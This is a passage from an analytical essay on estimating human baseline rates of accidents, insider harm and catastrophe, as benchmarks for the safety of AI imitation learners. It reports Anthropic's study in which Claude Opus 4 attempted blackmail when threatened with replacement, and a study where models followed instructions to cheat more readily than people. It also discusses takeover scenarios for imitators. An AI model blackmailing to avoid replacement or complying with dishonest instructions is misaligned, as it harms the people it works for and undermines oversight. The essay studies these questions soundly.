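These counts can't serve as failure rates for real plants. The researchers chose unusually difficult accidents and often set tighter deadlines than a plant's safety analysis would. The samples are also too small to establish a low rate. Crews that failed 19% of the time would still have a one-in-twenty chance of completing 14 runs without a failure. The rate also depends on which crews are counted. SPAR-H estimates the error rate of an average crew, but crews in the simulator differed greatly in how they communicated and shared out the work.

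Misunderstanding the state of the plant did more harm than slips, which crews could often catch quickly. Some operators followed the written procedure so literally that they waited to act until conditions had worsened enough to match its wording. The NRC has since developed IDHEAS-ECA, a method for separately assessing whether people notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do, carry out the decision and coordinate with other teams.

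### Judgement in laboratories and cockpits

The best-known American figures for work with dangerous germs come from reports that laboratories must send to the government about "select agents", the germs and toxins that US law controls most tightly. Henkel, Miller and Weyant (2012), in *Monitoring Select Agent Theft, Loss and Release Reports in the United States 2004–2010*, counted 727 reports over seven years and 11 infections among laboratory workers. None of the infected workers died or passed the infection on. Roughly 10,000 people had approved access in a typical year, so the infection rate was about 1.6 per 10,000 people per year.

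That denominator is too large, because some people with approval seldom handle the germs, and not all of the work takes place in high-containment laboratories. The number of infections may be too low, because it depends on workers noticing and reporting that they are ill. Hours of work with live germs would be a better denominator, but the reports don't give that figure.

An infected worker is also a different event from an outbreak. In Beijing in 2004, researchers caught SARS at a virology institute that had failed to inactivate the virus properly. Nine people fell ill, and one, a researcher's mother, died. In 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used an inadequate method to kill anthrax bacteria and sent the material to laboratories that weren't equipped for live anthrax. Dozens of people may have been exposed, though none became ill. In both cases, staff trusted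 a procedure that hadn't worked, rather than making a physical slip. Nobody has a worldwide count of such procedures, so these cases don't give a failure rate.

Accident rates for airlines have a far better denominator because airlines count flights. IATA recorded seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about 17 per 100 million. The rate of fatal accidents caused by crew slips and misjudgements can be no higher than this, since the count also includes mechanical failures and other causes.

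Airlines can also measure some poor decisions directly. A plane coming in to land too fast, too high or badly lined up is on an "unstable approach", and airlines' rules generally require the crew to break off and try again, which is called a go-around. About 3.5% of approaches are unstable, and the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent research group, found in its project on go-around decisions (2017) that crews continue to land in about 97% of these cases. At those rates, crews on 40.6 million flights a year would break the rule about 1.4 million times, and nearly all of them would land safely. An imitator that learned this habit would have an excellent record only while runways and weather remained as favorable as they were for the pilots.

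### Deliberate harm by trusted staff

A pilot at the controls nearly always has the means to cause a disaster, so airline pilots are one of the few groups for which we can estimate how often people with that opportunity deliberately take it. Official investigators concluded that a pilot deliberately crashed a Royal Air Maroc flight in 1994, a LAM Mozambique flight in 2013 and the Germanwings flight in 2015. Investigators disagreed about the causes of the SilkAir crash in 1997 and the EgyptAir crash in 1999, and the official inquiry could not determine why Malaysia Airlines flight 370 was lost in 2014.

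Airlines worldwide flew about 700 million flights between 1994 and 2019. Three deliberate crashes would be one in about 230 million flights, and six would be one in about 115 million. Over a career of 15,000 short-haul flights, each with one other pilot, these rates imply that about one pilot in 15,000 to 30,000 would eventually crash a plane on purpose. This calculation assumes that all pilots pose the same risk, but the few who did it were clearly not typical. The rate also reflects medical checks and the presence of a second pilot, so it doesn't measure how often pilots would crash planes without these safeguards.

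Some thefts of nuclear material have been documented, but there is no public count of the people who had access to it. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian plant, was arrested with about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that he had taken home a little at a time. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, conclude that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of weapons-usable nuclear material whose circumstances are known. This finding doesn't give the chance that a given employee will steal. Calculating that chance would require a count of everyone with access in each country, and undetected thefts would still be missing.

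In the best-known biological case, letters containing anthrax killed five people and made 17 others ill in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at an Army laboratory, sent them by himself. Ivins died before trial, and a 2011 National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. No complete register of people with access to anthrax existed in 2001. If 10,000 people had similar access for 25 years, the rate would be one attack per 250,000 person-years, but both the number of people and the number of years are guesses.

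A count of spectacular attacks also misses smaller ones. In 1996 a worker at a Dallas hospital laboratory put *Shigella* bacteria from the lab's stock in pastries, and 12 colleagues fell ill. This case should count toward a baseline for misuse of laboratory germs, but not toward one for mass casualties.

### Putting people and models in the same situation

Experiments can measure how often people misbehave because the researcher decides how many get the chance to, a number that is missing for real misconduct. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis and colleagues paid participants more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported their own rolls, but only 12% to 16% were when they could leave the reporting to a machine by setting it a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

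In other experiments in the paper, people gave written instructions to another person or a language model. Human agents obeyed instructions to cheat fully in roughly 25% to 40% of cases, depending on the task, while the models obeyed in roughly 60% to 95%. Explicit prohibitions reduced this obedience but usually didn't eliminate it. The models were from 2023 and 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current models, but the human figures remain useful as a baseline.

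Even the closest pair of these figures differs by 20 percentage points, so the total variation distance between the models' choices and the human agents' choices in this situation was at least 0.2. This doesn't contradict the imitation theorems, because developers had trained the models further to follow instructions after they learned to predict human text. It shows that after such training, a model may comply where a person would refuse.

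Human and model rates of blackmail are harder to compare. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models the role of an email assistant at a fictional company. The model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. The researchers did not test people in the same scenario, so the human rate is a guess. Most people would probably expect it to be far below 96% among office workers. Testing volunteers in the assistant's role would show how people act in a role-play, where they have no real job to lose and no real victim.

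The same doubt applies to using small-stakes cheating as evidence about catastrophe. Raising the stakes does not always make people behave worse. In *Civic Honesty Around the Globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets in 40 countries. About 40% of the people who received a wallet with no money tried to contact its owner, compared with 51% when it contained money. Orders from an authority can make people behave worse. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, 26 of 40 participants obeyed orders to give what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest setting.

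Such experiments are most useful for showing which conditions change people's behaviour, such as being able to cheat without saying so explicitly. They are poor evidence of how often people commit rare and terrible acts, because they measure what ordinary participants tend to do, whereas a catastrophe may depend on one person in 100,000. If none of 1,000 volunteers committed such an act, the true rate could still be as high as three in 1,000. That is about 45 to 90 times the rate at which airline pilots appear to crash planes on purpose over a career.

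The table lists the human rates with their units so that readers don't accidentally compare a rate per flight with a rate per person.

| Task | Event | Rate | Unit | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear control room, ordinary burst tube | Isolating the leak too late | 1 in 14 | Crew run | Direct observation, but a tiny sample |
| The same, with failed radiation readings | Isolating the leak too late | 7 in 14 | Crew run | Direct observation of a deliberately hard case |
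| Nuclear control room, false valve indicator | Not ordering the backup valve closed within five minutes | 7 in 7 | Crew run | Direct observation of a deliberately hard case |
| Any task in SPAR-H | A single error | Floor of 10<sup>-5</sup> | Task | Convention, not a measurement |
| US work with select agents, 2004–2010 | Laboratory infection | About 1.6 per 10,000 | Person with access per year | Mandatory reports, with a rough denominator |
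| Airline flying, 2024 | Fatal accident from any accidental cause | About 17 per 100 million | Flight | Good count, but not only human error |
| Landing from an unstable approach | Continuing against the rules | About 97% | Unstable approach | Good for frequency, but says little about disasters |
| Airline flying, 1994–2019 | Deliberate crash by a pilot | About 0.4 to 0.9 per 100 million | Flight | Three to six cases, some disputed, and an estimated denominator |
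| Work with weapons-usable nuclear material | Theft by an insider | Unknown | None available | Known cases only |
| Work with anthrax, up to 2001 | Deliberate attack | Unknown | None available | One case, with no register of people with access |
| Reporting die rolls or income for someone else | Obeying an instruction to cheat fully | About 25% to 40% | Instruction | Controlled experiment with small stakes |
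| Office work under threat of replacement | Blackmail | Unknown | None available | Anthropic's test measured only models |

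## Estimating the rate of disasters that have not happened

Dividing cases by opportunities doesn't give a useful rate when there are no cases. To estimate a human baseline for a disaster that has never happened, a company can still use the length of the record without one, near misses and expert judgement.

### The rule of three

Suppose each of n rounds independently ends in disaster with probability p. The chance that all n rounds are clean is

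$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

This chance falls to 5% when np = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. The 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore

$$p \le \frac{3}{n},$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. For a courier who has driven 5,000 rounds without hitting anyone, the limit is six in 10,000. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that her rate is below that figure. It means that if her rate were higher, she would have had less than a one-in-20 chance of such a clean record.

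She would need three million rounds without hitting anyone to bring the limit down to one in a million, which would take 12,000 years at 250 rounds a year. If she hit someone once, the limit would rise from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and she would need about 4.7 million rounds.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A single death would raise the required distance. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, but Waymo's much larger fleet had driven almost that far by June 2026.

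Measuring a rate takes much longer than putting a limit on it, because the relative error shrinks only with the square root of the number of events. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate to within 20% of its true value requires observing about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

### Three billion clean hours

Aviation rules require far lower rates. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of fewer than 10<sup>-9</sup> catastrophic failures per hour for systems on airliners. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with one such system each would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in 30 years.

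By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour takes about 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> hours without a failure, or 340,000 years for one machine. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a limit of 10<sup>-9</sup> for a whole ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter. Engineers running 10,000 copies of a system that exactly met this limit would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

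Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help much. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military control program whose average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Testers find the common faults first, leaving many rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A courier's experience may similarly remove her everyday mistakes and leave the ones she has never had occasion to make. Any change in how she drives also makes her past record weaker evidence, since the change may have introduced a new mistake.

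Butler and Finelli note one exception. If a system receives only one input a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes about 16 days. A company could similarly put an imitator through millions of simulated emergencies, which it couldn't do with the courier. It could then measure the imitator directly, without her baseline, but the result would be only as reliable as the simulator.

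### What the company believed beforehand

The rule of three doesn't account for anything the company knew about the courier before her first round. Bayesian statistics represents that knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for her possible rates, and updates it using her record.

Laplace's rule starts by treating every disaster rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n rounds without a disaster, it gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that the next round ends in one. Littlewood and Strigini similarly derive that after t clean hours, someone with no prior knowledge should expect an even chance of another t clean hours. On this view, a courier with 5,000 clean rounds has even odds of completing another 5,000 and only about a 0.5% chance of completing another million.

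Other priors give very different answers from the same record. The confident company in the table starts as if it had already seen her drive a million clean rounds. The sceptical company considers rates of one in a million and 100 in a million equally likely.

| Prior | Expected collisions per million rounds, before any driving | After 5,000 clean rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 500,000 | 200 |
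| Confident | 1 | 0.995 |
| Sceptical | 50.5 | 38.5 |

A company learns much from a record without disasters only if it knew nothing about the disaster rate beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion about software. Someone who believes, after 1,000 hours of testing, that a program will probably run for a million hours without failing must have believed it almost as firmly before the test.

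The sceptical company would need about 46,000 clean rounds to lower its estimate to two in a million, whereas the rule of three requires 1.5 million. The company needs fewer because its prior allows only two possible rates. If the driver's real rate were ten in a million, she would have a 63% chance of driving 46,000 clean rounds, and the company would then be almost sure that her rate was one in a million.

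The courier's training could justify a strong prior, but that evidence also supports only limited confidence. If ten earlier graduates of her driving school all turned out to be safe, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 11/12 that the eleventh is safe. Littlewood and Strigini use this argument against trusting a new program just because its developers' methods have always worked before.

### Why a thousand couriers may count as one

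A company with 1,000 couriers could record 1.25 million clean rounds in five years, which gives an upper limit of 2.4 disasters per million rounds. But suppose that about once every ten years, a storm occurs in which all the couriers would misjudge the same bridge. Because they all face the same weather, the company has only five years of evidence about this hazard, no matter how many couriers it employs. The rule of three then allows up to 0.6 such disasters a year, and the company had about a 60% chance of seeing no such storm in those five years.

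The seven reactor crews misled by a false valve indicator shared a weakness that no number of successful runs with a working indicator would have revealed.

People can also fail together without influencing each other, simply because some situations are harder than others. Littlewood and Strigini explain this for separately written programs: if one fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so the other is more likely to fail on it too. Let θ be the probability that a person fails in a given situation. If two people face the same situation and decide separately, then

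$$P(\text{both fail}) = (\text{mean of }\theta)^2 + \text{variance of }\theta.$$

Suppose one junction in 1,000 is so confusing that any courier makes a dangerous mistake there 10% of the time, and that nobody makes one anywhere else. The average rate is 10<sup>-4</sup> per junction. Two couriers would both make a mistake at a rate of 10<sup>-5</sup>, whereas the rate would be 10<sup>-8</sup> if their mistakes were independent. Requiring a second courier to make the mistake too therefore cuts the risk tenfold rather than ten-thousandfold.

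Littlewood, Popov and Strigini review the evidence on separately developed programs in *Modelling software design diversity* and conclude that using several makes a system somewhat more reliable. But Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment could show that such programs fail independently at the very low rates that matter. To check, engineers would have to wait for joint failures, which are too rare to observe in the time they have.

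### Building an estimate from near misses

Near misses provide more data than disasters. An analyst can divide the path to a disaster into steps, estimate the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these chances. If a disaster takes four steps, each with a chance of one in 100, its rate is 10<sup>-8</sup>. Testing that rate directly takes 300 million trials without a disaster, but 300 trials in which a step could happen and doesn't are enough to bound the chance of that step at one in 100.

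This approach needs fewer trials only if researchers can stage the later steps. In ordinary work, one trial in a million would reach the fourth step, so collecting 300 examples would take 300 million trials. Researchers can break the instruments in a reactor simulator on purpose, but they can't stage a nuclear crisis with real presidents and missiles.

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, applied the method to nuclear war in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). Hellman considered crises like the one over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 and used four figures:

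1. Events that could start such a crisis happen about three times in 50 years, or 0.06 a year.
2. One in three of them becomes a crisis as serious as Cuba.
3. The chance that someone then uses a nuclear weapon is between 0.1 and 0.5.
4. The chance that this leads to full-scale war is also between 0.1 and 0.5.

The product is between 0.0002 and 0.005 a year. The rates for the first two steps come from history, although deciding which events to count takes judgement. The last two steps have never happened in such a crisis, so Hellman had to guess their probabilities. Each guess has a fivefold range, and together they produce the entire 25-fold spread in the answer.

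### False alarms of a nuclear attack

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) examines a different path, in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch what they think is a counterattack. Several such alarms have occurred. In 1979 somebody loaded a training tape into the US warning system, and in 1980 a computer chip failed. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as American missiles, and in 1995 a Norwegian research rocket alarmed the Russians.

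In the US system that Barrett and colleagues describe, a signal from one kind of sensor leads to a Missile Display Conference, where operators check it. If a second kind of sensor confirms the signal, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are highly confident that the attack is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference, which brings in the president. Barrett and colleagues assume in their model that the Russian system works in much the same way.

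The United States held 999 first-level conferences over false alarms from 1977 to 1983, between 43 and 255 a year. The model's figures imply six second-level conferences in the same period, a rate that would give about 32 from 1975 to 2012. For later steps that had effectively never happened, Barrett and colleagues used the same uniform prior as Laplace's rule. With that prior, if none of the 32 went further, the average estimate of the probability that the next one would is one in 34.

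We have almost no evidence about what leaders would do at the final step. If we count the Norwegian rocket as one alarm that reached a president and didn't lead to a launch, Laplace's rule gives a one-in-three chance of a launch next time. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that uniform priors probably overstate some of the chances. But their model leaves out many ways the system could fail, so it may still understate the total risk.

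The model's median estimate is a 0.9% chance of an inadvertent launch per year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the median falls to 0.3%, with a range of 0.001% to 5%. A rate as high as 7% a year is unlikely, because the chance of no such launch in the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 would then have been only about 7%.

Barrett and colleagues also found that the inputs contributing most to the spread included how long leaders have to decide, how many second-level alarms occur each year, whether the apparent attack comes from land or from a submarine, and how likely leaders are to launch. A submarine close to the coast can leave leaders with effectively no time to decide. In the model, moving both countries' submarines away from each other's coasts cut the median from 0.9% to 0.3%. The probability of nuclear terrorism is very uncertain, but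 it hardly affected the spread because terrorism causes so few of the alarms.

The model's risk estimate is sensitive to the prior. For example, halving the number of false alarms reduces the estimated risk by less than half. With fewer past alarms, there is less evidence that people reject them, so the model gives a higher chance that the next one reaches a president.

An imitator of a national leader would copy only the decision whether to launch, since the sensors and submarines are part of its environment. The human baseline therefore depends on how likely the leader is to launch after a false alarm, which is the probability the historical record has the least evidence about.

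Inadvertent launch is only one route to nuclear war. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett distinguish 14 scenarios in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*. No nuclear war has occurred in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If the combined risk from all scenarios had been constant, the rule of three would put its upper bound at about 4% a year.

### Asking experts and forecasters

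For some disasters, analysts have neither a useful record nor an agreed list of the steps that would lead to them, so they ask people to estimate the probability. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that humanity has about a one-in-six chance of suffering an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, which he defined as extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. He put the risk from AI that doesn't share human values at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in 30 and from nuclear war at one in 1,000. These figures are one person's judgement, and Ord wrote that each could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three.

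In 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 80 experts, most of them specialists in particular risks, and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting ordinary events such as elections. Over several months they made forecasts, argued with each other and revised their numbers. The table gives each group's median forecasts for 2100.

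| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction caused by an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

The experts' estimate for a catastrophe is about twice the superforecasters', but their estimate for extinction by an engineered pathogen is 100 times as high. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. In the institute's 2024 follow-up, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics debated for about two months. At the end, the median probability given for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the sceptical group.

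In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts and found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate. Both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI about a 2% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts about 9%, but AI reached that standard in July 2025. People who did better on short-term questions did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, so this check doesn't show which group to believe about extinction.

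A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is also weak evidence that their very small probability estimates are accurate. By the rule of three, a forecaster would need to make about 30,000 independent forecasts of one in 10,000, and see none of the events happen, to show that such events are that rare.

These forecasts have two further problems as a human baseline. They cover everything humanity might do by 2100, not the behaviour of one demonstrator on one task. And much of the risk they describe comes from AI, including more than half of Ord's one in six. A company that used the total to judge whether an AI system was as safe as people would be counting the danger from AI as part of the human record.

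### Disasters that would leave no one to record them

If a disaster had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that historical records therefore understate such risks. In their example, there is a probability P of 0.5 that a supervolcano erupts in a given million years, and a probability Q of 0.1 that humanity survives if it does. Among the cases where people are still around afterwards, the share with an eruption in the past is

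$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ} = \frac{1}{11}.$$

The true probability of an eruption is 5.5 times the estimate from the historical record. As Q, the probability that humanity survives the event, approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no reliable estimate for events that would certainly end humanity.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The calculation starts with a known eruption rate and predicts what survivors will find, whereas someone estimating a risk starts with the record and has to infer the rate. If the chance of an eruption in each period is p, the probability of k eruptions in n periods, all of which humanity survives, is

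$$\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,Q^k.$$

The factor Q<sup>k</sup> is the same for every value of p, so it doesn't affect which values the record supports. The best-supported value is still k/n, the observed frequency. Survivors are likely to find fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but their survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and the two effects cancel out. With no eruptions, the formula becomes (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, as in the rule of three.

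Thomas also imagines a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. The Martian reads Earth's geological record and estimates the eruption rate in the ordinary way. A human with the same record knows no more about volcanoes than the Martian, so Thomas argues that they should reach the same estimate.

The premise that remains in dispute is Thomas's assumption that if we know the chance of an event, our confidence in it should normally equal that chance, even when the event affects how many people will ever exist. Under some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world, this is false, because discovering that you are a particular person is evidence for a world with fewer people in it. Thomas expects the premise to be controversial but thinks ordinary reasoning about chances shouldn't depend on such theories. The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* also defends the simple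 estimate, though its author is extremely uncertain.

In at least one case, the dispute makes little practical difference. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, estimated how often a cosmic disaster might destroy planets like ours, using a method meant to avoid the selection effect. They reasoned that if such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed fairly late. Their 95% upper limit is one disaster per 2.5 billion years. Thomas gets one per 4.5 billion years by applying the ordinary method to the whole age of the universe, so the answers differ by less than a factor of two.

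Even if Ćirković and colleagues are right, their correction can't multiply the estimated risk by more than 1/Q, where Q is the chance that humanity survives the disaster. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving a nuclear war, the correction would raise the estimated risk of such a war by at most 11%. The short record is a much bigger problem. Our species has survived for about 200,000 years, which limits the rate of natural extinction to around 1.5 in 100,000 a year if that rate has been constant. But people have had nuclear weapons for only about 80 years, and many newer technologies for far less time.

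### Which estimates a bound could use

Measuring the human baseline much more precisely than the imitation error does little to tighten an imitator's bound. If the error is 10<sup>-4</sup> per round and a company can show that the baseline is below 3 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, the bound is 1.3 × 10<sup>-4</sup>, and a safer courier would lower it only slightly. 100,000 disaster-free rounds, which 80 couriers would drive in five years, would be enough to show this if the couriers had no serious weakness in common. The imitator would then have to copy the group, because the record bounds only the group's average rate and not each courier's.

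The table gives the lowest rate that each kind of evidence could reasonably support. The limit for flights assumes a disaster that never happened on any of the roughly 700 million flights from 1994 to 2019.

| Evidence | Approximate result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One courier's clean career of 10,000 rounds | Below 3 × 10<sup>-4</sup> per round | She may change, or never have met the dangerous situation |
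| A clean record over 700 million flights | Below 4 × 10<sup>-9</sup> per flight | Crews may share a weakness that nothing has yet exposed |
| Steps that researchers can stage in a simulator | 10<sup>-4</sup> to 10<sup>-5</sup> per task | Analysts can't assume that errors are independent |
| Barrett and colleagues' model of inadvertent nuclear launch | 2 × 10<sup>-4</sup> to 7 × 10<sup>-2</sup> per year | Hardly any data on the last steps |
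| Tournament forecasts of extinction from any cause | About 10<sup>-4</sup> to 10<sup>-3</sup> per year | Nobody can check them, and they include the risk from AI |

Like SPAR-H, British nuclear guidance set a minimum failure rate for analysts to assume, which for safety-critical software was one failure in 10,000 demands. A similar minimum would be sensible for a human baseline that is supported by argument instead of a long record.

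For routine work with millions of recorded trials, counting can give a baseline low enough for the simple additive bound, but not for the 2022 imitation theorem. Estimates for nuclear war and other threats to civilization are annual rates for whole countries or all humanity, and they are uncertain by a factor of ten to several hundred. They could support a rough upper limit of a few per cent a year, but not a claim that a particular demonstrator's risk of causing a disaster is at most one in a million per decision.

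## Whether the human record applies to powers no human has held

People may have gone a long time without causing a disaster only because they lacked the means. For example, the fact that no courier has destroyed a city with a van isn't evidence of couriers' self-restraint, because a van can't destroy a city. If engineers gave an imitator powers that no person has held, the human record might be equally weak evidence of how it would use them.

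### The argument from the absence of world rulers

Cohen and Hutter base their case for the safety of imitators on a record of this kind. The preprint of their paper gives what they call a simple argument:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who did so would accept human extinction.
3. An imitator that took total control and then let humanity die out would therefore be "an extremely poor imitation of any human".
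4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.

They conclude that such an imitator would very likely not cause extinction in this way, and that anyone who thinks otherwise must defend every step carefully. Most of the preprint responds to six counterarguments, most of which involve a subprogram that takes over the imitator for its own ends. That is a different objection from the one considered here. The abstract of the version that Cohen and Hutter published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025 lists the same six counterarguments but, unlike the preprint's abstract, doesn't mention the simple argument.

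The simple argument covers only the route to extinction in which the imitator first makes everyone defenceless. An imitator that released a pathogen without controlling anybody would not conflict with the first premise.

When Vasco Grilo posted Cohen and Hutter's preprint on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024, the researcher Matthew Barnett agreed with its conclusion but thought its argument was weak. He wrote that no human has gained total control over humanity because none has been able to, not because everyone who had the chance turned it down, and that we have "zero data" on what people would do with such power. Barnett thought imitators were probably safe because imitation was unlikely to give them godlike abilities, but he considered it unsound to rely on their weakness in the long run.

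Grilo replied that few people want that much power. Someone with $10 million would rather invest it safely than take large risks to reach $10 trillion, and a good imitator would share this preference. People also tend to gain power gradually, so an imitator that seized it suddenly would be imitating them poorly. Grilo also expected there to be many imitators, because new technologies have usually spread across the economy, and these imitators would hold each other in check. Finally, Grilo argued that people who seek power have a reason to avoid human extinction, because they want power partly to win praise from others.

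Barnett accepted that imitators would probably avoid very large risks, but answered that people gain power slowly because they have no faster way. Barnett would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted $10 trillion without others' consent, if they could keep and spend it. Neither of them had data on this.

Part of Cohen and Hutter's own paper supports Barnett's reading. One of the six arguments comes from a story by Gwern Branwen, in which an AI starts to play the part of a superintelligence that takes over the world. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author could never write a plan that would work, so an imitator of that author couldn't either. This is a good answer, but it relies on humans being unable to write such a plan.

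"Zero data" is a slight exaggeration, because people's attempts to do things beyond their power are also data. Many rulers have tried to conquer their neighbours, and a few have tried to conquer whole continents, but hardly anyone has tried to kill everybody. The premise that very few people would accept extinction is therefore still fairly plausible, although "very few" might mean one in a hundred or one in a billion. The premise that nobody has ever controlled humanity is true but provides little evidence about what people want. Neither premise does much to rule out a disaster short of extinction. Grilo agreed that there would be a significant risk of tyranny if a random person suddenly gained control over everyone, but thought that such a sudden gain was very unlikely.

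### Separating the chance from the choice

Let O be the event that someone has the means to cause the disaster B. If nobody can cause B without the means, then

$$P(B) = P(O) \times P(B \mid O).$$

The last factor is the rate given opportunity. A record of ordinary lives bounds the product. When P(O) is tiny, the product is tiny no matter what people would do if they had the means.

The Population Reference Bureau, an American research group, estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born, and none of them has caused human extinction. Leaving aside whether survivors can learn anything from having survived, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 divided by 117 billion, or about 3 × 10<sup>-11</sup>, on the chance per life of causing it. But the closest anyone has come to having the means is the power to order large-scale nuclear war, which only about 30 people have held.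 None of them has ordered such a war, and for 30 people the rule of three gives a limit of 10%.

Both limits come from the same evidence:

$$\frac{3}{117\text{ billion}} = \frac{30}{117\text{ billion}} \times \frac{3}{30}.$$

The first factor on the right is the share of people who ever had the means, about one in four billion. The second is the limit on how often those people would use them. Giving an imitator the means sets P(O) to 1, so the first factor no longer lowers the limit. The relevant limit is then 10%, and quoting 3 × 10<sup>-11</sup> would understate it by a factor of about four billion.

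The theorems on imitation remain true for powers no human has held, but their human baseline has to be the rate for a person with those same powers.

A small imitation error may also become large when the imitator's situation changes. Suppose that the means to cause a disaster are available in one recorded round in a million, that the person never uses them, and that the imitator always does. If the two behave identically otherwise, the total variation distance between them over whole rounds is only one in a million. An engineer who had somehow established that e was below 10<sup>-4</sup> would have no reason to suspect this difference. If the engineer then put the imitator in a job where it had the means in every round, the distance would be 1.

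So we don't know what a person would do with the new powers, or whether the imitator would do the same. Premise 4 of the simple argument, that an advanced imitator imitates well, is most plausible where the imitator has examples to learn from.

### Counting the leaders

The 117 billion figure is rough because it depends on guesses about prehistoric birth rates, and a large share of the people it counts died as children. Excluding half of the total would only double the limit, to about 5 × 10<sup>-11</sup>.

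The count of leaders matters more. Fourteen American presidents have had nuclear weapons, starting with Harry Truman. About ten Soviet and Russian leaders have had them, depending on whether we count Georgy Malenkov, who briefly shared power after Stalin. Adding six Chinese leaders gives 30, although China's arsenal was small for decades. The table shows how the 95% limit, calculated with the exact formula instead of the rule of three, changes with the choice of countries.

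| Leaders counted | Approximate number | Upper limit on the rate given opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| American and Soviet or Russian | 24 | 12% |
| The same, plus Chinese | 30 | 10% |
| The same, plus British and French | 55 | 5% |
| All states that have had nuclear weapons | 80 | 4% |

These figures assume that no leader on the list has caused the event, but whether that is true depends on how the event is defined. Truman, the first leader able to use nuclear weapons, ordered the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, which killed more than 100,000 people. Those two bombs were most of the US arsenal, so this was not large-scale nuclear war by later standards. But if the event is any use of nuclear weapons in war, one leader in 30 has caused it, and the upper limit rises to about 15%.

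This record is too short to distinguish a low rate from a very low one. If each leader had a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war, there would still be a 74% chance that none of 30 leaders started one. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million leaders, or eight million years at the pace of the nuclear age so far.

Time in office adds little information. The 30 leaders held power for about 220 years between them, which gives a limit of 1.4% a year, but few of those years contained a serious crisis.

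It is also unclear how far their restraint would carry over to someone with total control. A ruler with no rivals would not have to fear nuclear retaliation, as every leader since 1949 has, but would also have less reason to attack anyone. The nearest thing to a test is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. Truman did not use the monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, which is mildly reassuring, though it is only one case.

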